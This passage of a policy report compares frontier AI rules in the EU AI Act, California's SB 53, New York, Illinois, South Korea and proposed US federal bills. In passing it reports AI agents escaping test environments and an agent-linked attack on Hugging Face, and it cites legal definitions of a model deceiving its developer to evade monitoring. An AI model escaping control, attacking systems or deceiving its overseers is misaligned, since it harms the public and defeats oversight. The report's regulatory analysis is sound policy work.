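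One proposed reform would define systemic risk separately from the list of models that carry extra duties. Legislators could then exempt small companies to save them money, or set a compute threshold because it is easy to apply, without implying that every other model is safe. This would be a clear improvement, and it would make most of the argument over the word "specific" unnecessary.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

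Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats

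These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models, and they still apply if the provider publishes the weights under an open licence. If the start-up in the example had done so, it would still have to evaluate its model and report incidents.

The Act states the duties in a few lines. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, but those that don't sign it have to do so in another way.

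According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code was a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who also wanted to cover harms such as discrimination. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The four named risks cover more than the cyber-only American threshold of 2026. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the AI Office will give these much attention. Although they are probably right, the four named risks are a sensible place to start for a scheme meant to identify unusually dangerous models.

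The Code also covers how a company organises its safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules would not show whether a model can build a weapon, but they could have helped with the 2026 failures of containment and monitoring, where companies already had clever tests and written policies.

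The AI Act may leave a gap for models built into very large online platforms and search engines, which already have to manage systemic risks under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under a recital of the AI Act, the companies that run them are presumed to have met the corresponding AI duties unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if a company assesses the model and the platform together. A false answer that might reach one person through a chatbot could reach millions at the top of a search page.

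### Powers since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Models already on the market when the duties began to apply in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Officials would normally start with a request for information. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

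The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is more than a year's sales, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

These powers are slower than the American export controls, but they apply regardless of a user's nationality and come with published grounds that a provider can challenge.

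### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq divides them into two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

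The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic a narrower set of questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. The scientific panel contributed to the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies also had to explain how they had changed their safety practices as a result.

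Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on incident reports, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took several days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

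These requests are not findings that a company broke the law, and they don't designate any model. However, the extra questions under Article 55 imply that the AI Office already treats some models as having systemic risk.

### What was public by December 2026

By early December, the Commission did not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires. No successful objection, qualified alert or designation on the Commission's own initiative was publicly known either. The Commission did not mention an alert in its account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November. The lack of public information is only weak evidence about objections and alerts, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce them.

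The threshold also appeared unchanged. The 27 July 2026 version of the official text still set it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and no later revision was known.

The lack of a published list of models with systemic risk is harder to excuse than the lack of designations. Dozens of models probably exceed the threshold, and the Commission can leave out trade secrets. Hospitals and banks could use even a bare list of names to see which models carry the extra duties. Outside researchers could use it to spot a model the Commission had overlooked, the kind of mistake the alert procedure exists to correct.

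### Objections and the Commission's answers

Companies that build general-purpose models, and some governments, have complained mostly about the compute threshold. The Commission can reply that companies have an objection procedure and that it can change the threshold, but it has not used that power, which makes the reply less persuasive. The criteria in Annex XIII are also vague. Virkkunen has said that officials will advise companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, but a few worked examples of designation would help them more.

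Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The rules apply to models on the EU market, but agents in a company's private test may be running on a model that nobody can buy. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. Virkkunen argues more broadly that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which is convincing for a model that the developer later releases in Europe but much less so for one it never releases.

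People worried about safety have more reason to complain about the AI Office's capacity. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each one occupied four people for three months, the whole unit could complete 36 evaluations a year, with nobody left to read incident reports or answer objections. The Commission can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but neither replaces full-time testers.

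The European Commission is also considering whether outsiders could do more of the evaluation work. Its *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems and staff over an extended period. These evaluators could examine models before release and read the internal records of an incident, which they could not do in a short test of a finished product. But a developer could influence them more easily, since they would work beside its staff every day. The AI Office has asked for proposals on who should qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators could publish, and on what grounds a company could delay publication.

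## State laws, South Korea's act and the bills before Congress

A law can impose duties on an AI developer without any official making a decision about a particular model. Under California's SB 53 and similar laws, a developer compares its compute and revenue with figures in the statute, and its duties begin if it is above them. A state agency therefore doesn't need a large testing staff before the law can take effect. But the laws don't require any official to find out whether a model is dangerous, and in California no official can stop the release of a dangerous one.

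### Who California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 was the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

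Under the act, a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold. Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the first has $200 million in annual revenue while the second has $2 billion. Both must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only the second must publish a safety framework and its assessments of catastrophic risk.

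### What developers must publish

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists developers' main duties: publish a framework, issue a report before giving outsiders access to each new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

In the framework, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from its internal use of its models. The developer chooses its danger thresholds, but the act requires it to follow the framework it has written. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A change like Anthropic's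 new threshold for novel biological weapons would need such a justification.

This arrangement improves on the frameworks of 2024 by making a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also rewards vagueness. A company is much more likely to break a promise to delay any model scoring above 60% on a named test than a promise to apply "appropriate mitigations". Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks were already vague about tolerable risk, and SB 53 gives company lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

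The report on a new model is due by the day of release. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

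### Incidents and deadlines in California

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

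The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the same deadlines. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

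The injury requirement keeps this list short. If a foreign spy copied the full weights of the world's best hacking model, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the deception clause applied, which the company could have disputed.

Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are the part of SB 53 most likely to give officials early warning, because they cover models developers have not yet released.

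### What the state can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

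None of these powers lets the office order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large, so such a company will probably worry more about bad publicity.

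SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The act gives officials no right to inspect a model, so a worried employee may be their best source of information.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two groups of developers. The Legislature must pass an amendment to change these definitions, so they can't change as quickly as the European Commission's compute threshold could. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict.

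### How New York, Illinois and South Korea differ

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, in force from 1 January 2027, drops that ban and largely follows California's text. It differs mostly in supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

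Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. California only requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, so a company could comply by describing a very limited role for them. An annual audit would also give Illinois evidence of how closely staff follow the developer's framework.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to give more information to the government. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Besides the compute threshold, under a decree, coverage also depends on whether the model uses the most advanced technology and whether it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, which takes more judgement than measuring compute. The maximum fine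 is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a company that spends billions on training, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. AISI tests models whose developers agree to it or whose weights anyone can download, and it has no legal power to designate a model or block its release.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

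Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering frontier models, workforce development and international standards.

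The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by money as well as compute. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the day of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
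| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework, hire an annual compliance auditor, register, and report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed organisation that continuously assesses whether the safeguards are adequate |

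A developer must exceed both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so a laboratory with rich investors but no customers would stay in the lowest tier, as it would under SB 53.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations became able to help design a pathogen, only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

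Its list of incidents is better than California's because a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of linking it to its own agents. However, "loss of control" is undefined, and companies will disagree about how far an agent has to stray before the incident counts.

### Licensed verification organisations

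A licensed verification organisation would assess whether a company's framework is good enough, which is more useful than checking whether the company follows it, as a compliance auditor does. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval.

It would then judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic. The bill gives no method for weighing one against the other, so two honest organisations could easily disagree.

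The organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the organisation would have to send a further report within seven days. If it decided that inadequate mitigation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

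Because the developer would hire the organisation, a lenient assessor would have an obvious commercial advantage. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an organisation whose verified models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and recommended a proper fix. But the bill would also shield these organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. GAO would report every year on whether the market was independent enough. The requirement would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on a client.

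### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
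2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis.
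4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The courts generally couldn't review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without having to persuade a judge. A developer could ask the Secretary at any time to rescind an order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

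#### The evidence an order needs

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. It excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from sources other than foundation models. A model's advice therefore wouldn't count if a library book offered similar advice, but it could count if only other chatbots did. The Berkeley researchers preferred this fixed baseline, although another clause makes it less clear by covering only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free open-weight model is publicly available.

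The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as any "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this covers a model that poses a catastrophic risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. That would make the emergency power an ordinary power to stop dangerous models, so Congress should specify whether the disaster must also be imminent.

The rules on technical evidence also give the Secretary an incentive not to publish assessment methods. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. A Secretary who has published no methods doesn't have to prepare an assessment. The simplest remedy would be a deadline for publishing the methods.

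#### What section 8 would have changed in June

Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic which circumstances made Fable 5 dangerous and what would end the order. Anthropic could have demanded the evidence at a hearing, with a decision due by 22 July. The real order ended on 30 June, so the written reasons would probably have mattered more than the hearing.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export law for that purpose, but they could still impose export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

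The section deals unusually well with distillation because, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models of any size trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, so it wouldn't apply to an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

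### The fight over state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" covers obligations under a law already in force, such as SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which removes most of the doubt about what the sponsors intend. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have limited the restriction to three years, but the July bill sets no end date for it.

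Industry groups argue that a single standard would be cheaper. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, while the bill would displace rules on only three subjects. California's and New York's frontier laws are so similar that complying with both should cost a large developer little more than complying with one.

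On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would clearly replace California's 15-day deadline because it is shorter. It is harder to compare a state audit that covers more companies with a federal assessment that goes deeper. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective.

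### The October draft and mandatory review

On 16 October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays Politico's report, describes the bill's main terms. The harm threshold is as large as California's, and the danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier laboratories, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

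The department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could intervene. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since Commerce had shut off its two best models four months earlier, but that doesn't make the idea bad. Under the proposal, a judge in June could have asked whether anyone had tested what the Fable 5 bypass added, and officials would have had to answer before the order took effect. This review would delay orders, which matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

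The best arrangement is probably an executive order that takes effect at once but expires within days unless a judge extends it. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are too long for this purpose.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review. The FRONTIER Act and the October draft, by contrast, rely mostly on private assessors to warn of risks, and Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer. Mandatory review would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny by staying quiet. But the government would need far more testers than CAISI has, and slow reviews could delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

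Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed that attack two days before the bill was introduced.

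### Where the proposals stood after the midterms

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in November's elections. When they take control in January 2027, they will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Any law on frontier models will therefore need Republican votes, and probably President Trump's signature.

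- **FRONTIER Act:** It was still pending in committee. Trahan was reworking it, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, which also include audits of AI systems that help build new models. She had not released the full revised text by 29 November.
- **Anthropic's draft:** It had no publicly known sponsor in Congress.
- **Mandatory review:** Gottheimer's call had not become law.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** It was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Representative Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted to pass it before the old Congress ended.

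Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* names John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as the drafters of a Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks, probably the same one.

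Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include or whether to override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. For now, most of the binding U.S. duties on frontier developers come from state law.

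### A weapons finding a week before release

Suppose a very large developer in California plans to release a model on a Monday. A week earlier, its own testers switch off the filters and find that the model can guide a trained scientist through a step in making a biological weapon that no public source explains. With the filters on, they still get the same help in a few of every hundred attempts. Suppose also that whichever federal proposal applies is already law and that the company has an outside evaluator.

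| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the finding itself count as an incident to report? | No | No | Unclear |
| Who must learn of it before release? | Nobody in government | The Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours, if the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if an evaluator finds an imminent risk |
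| What must the public learn? | A summary of the risk assessment by release day, with redactions | The assessment and its results by release day, with redactions | A transparency report, at a time the press accounts don't give |
| Who could stop the release? | Only the developer | The Commerce Secretary, immediately | A federal judge, at the department's request |

Under SB 53, the company's discovery of a dangerous capability does not count as an incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline applies. The company must follow its own framework, and releasing the model would be a violation if the framework forbids release at this level of danger. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but only after the violation. Officials might learn of the capability earlier from an employee.

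The FRONTIER Act has the same gap in the developer's own duties. Its 72-hour deadline for incidents covers theft, harm, loss of control and deception, but a model that answers a dangerous question as instructed falls into none of these categories. The warning would have to come from the verification organisation, which is entitled to see the test results on request. If it reached its conclusion on Wednesday, it would have to alert the Secretary by Saturday, or by Monday, the day of release, if it took until Friday. The Secretary could then block the model, or allow it only for vetted laboratories or with better filters.

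Under the October draft, the evaluator could reach the department just as quickly, but officials would still need a judge's approval. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, although the press accounts don't describe the procedure the draft provides. The company might also argue that the danger is not imminent, since an attacker would need months to build anything. If the testers had found a chemical weapons capability instead, the draft might not apply, because the accounts mention only biological weapons.

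The outcome is worse if the company is smaller. A developer with $800 million in revenue and $4 billion in spending over three years would have an annual compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act but no verification organisation. Nobody would have to tell the Secretary anything before Monday. Congress could fix this with little added burden by requiring every frontier developer to report such a finding within 72 hours and before any release. A mandatory government review would also fix it if the review took place before release and included the developer's own test results.
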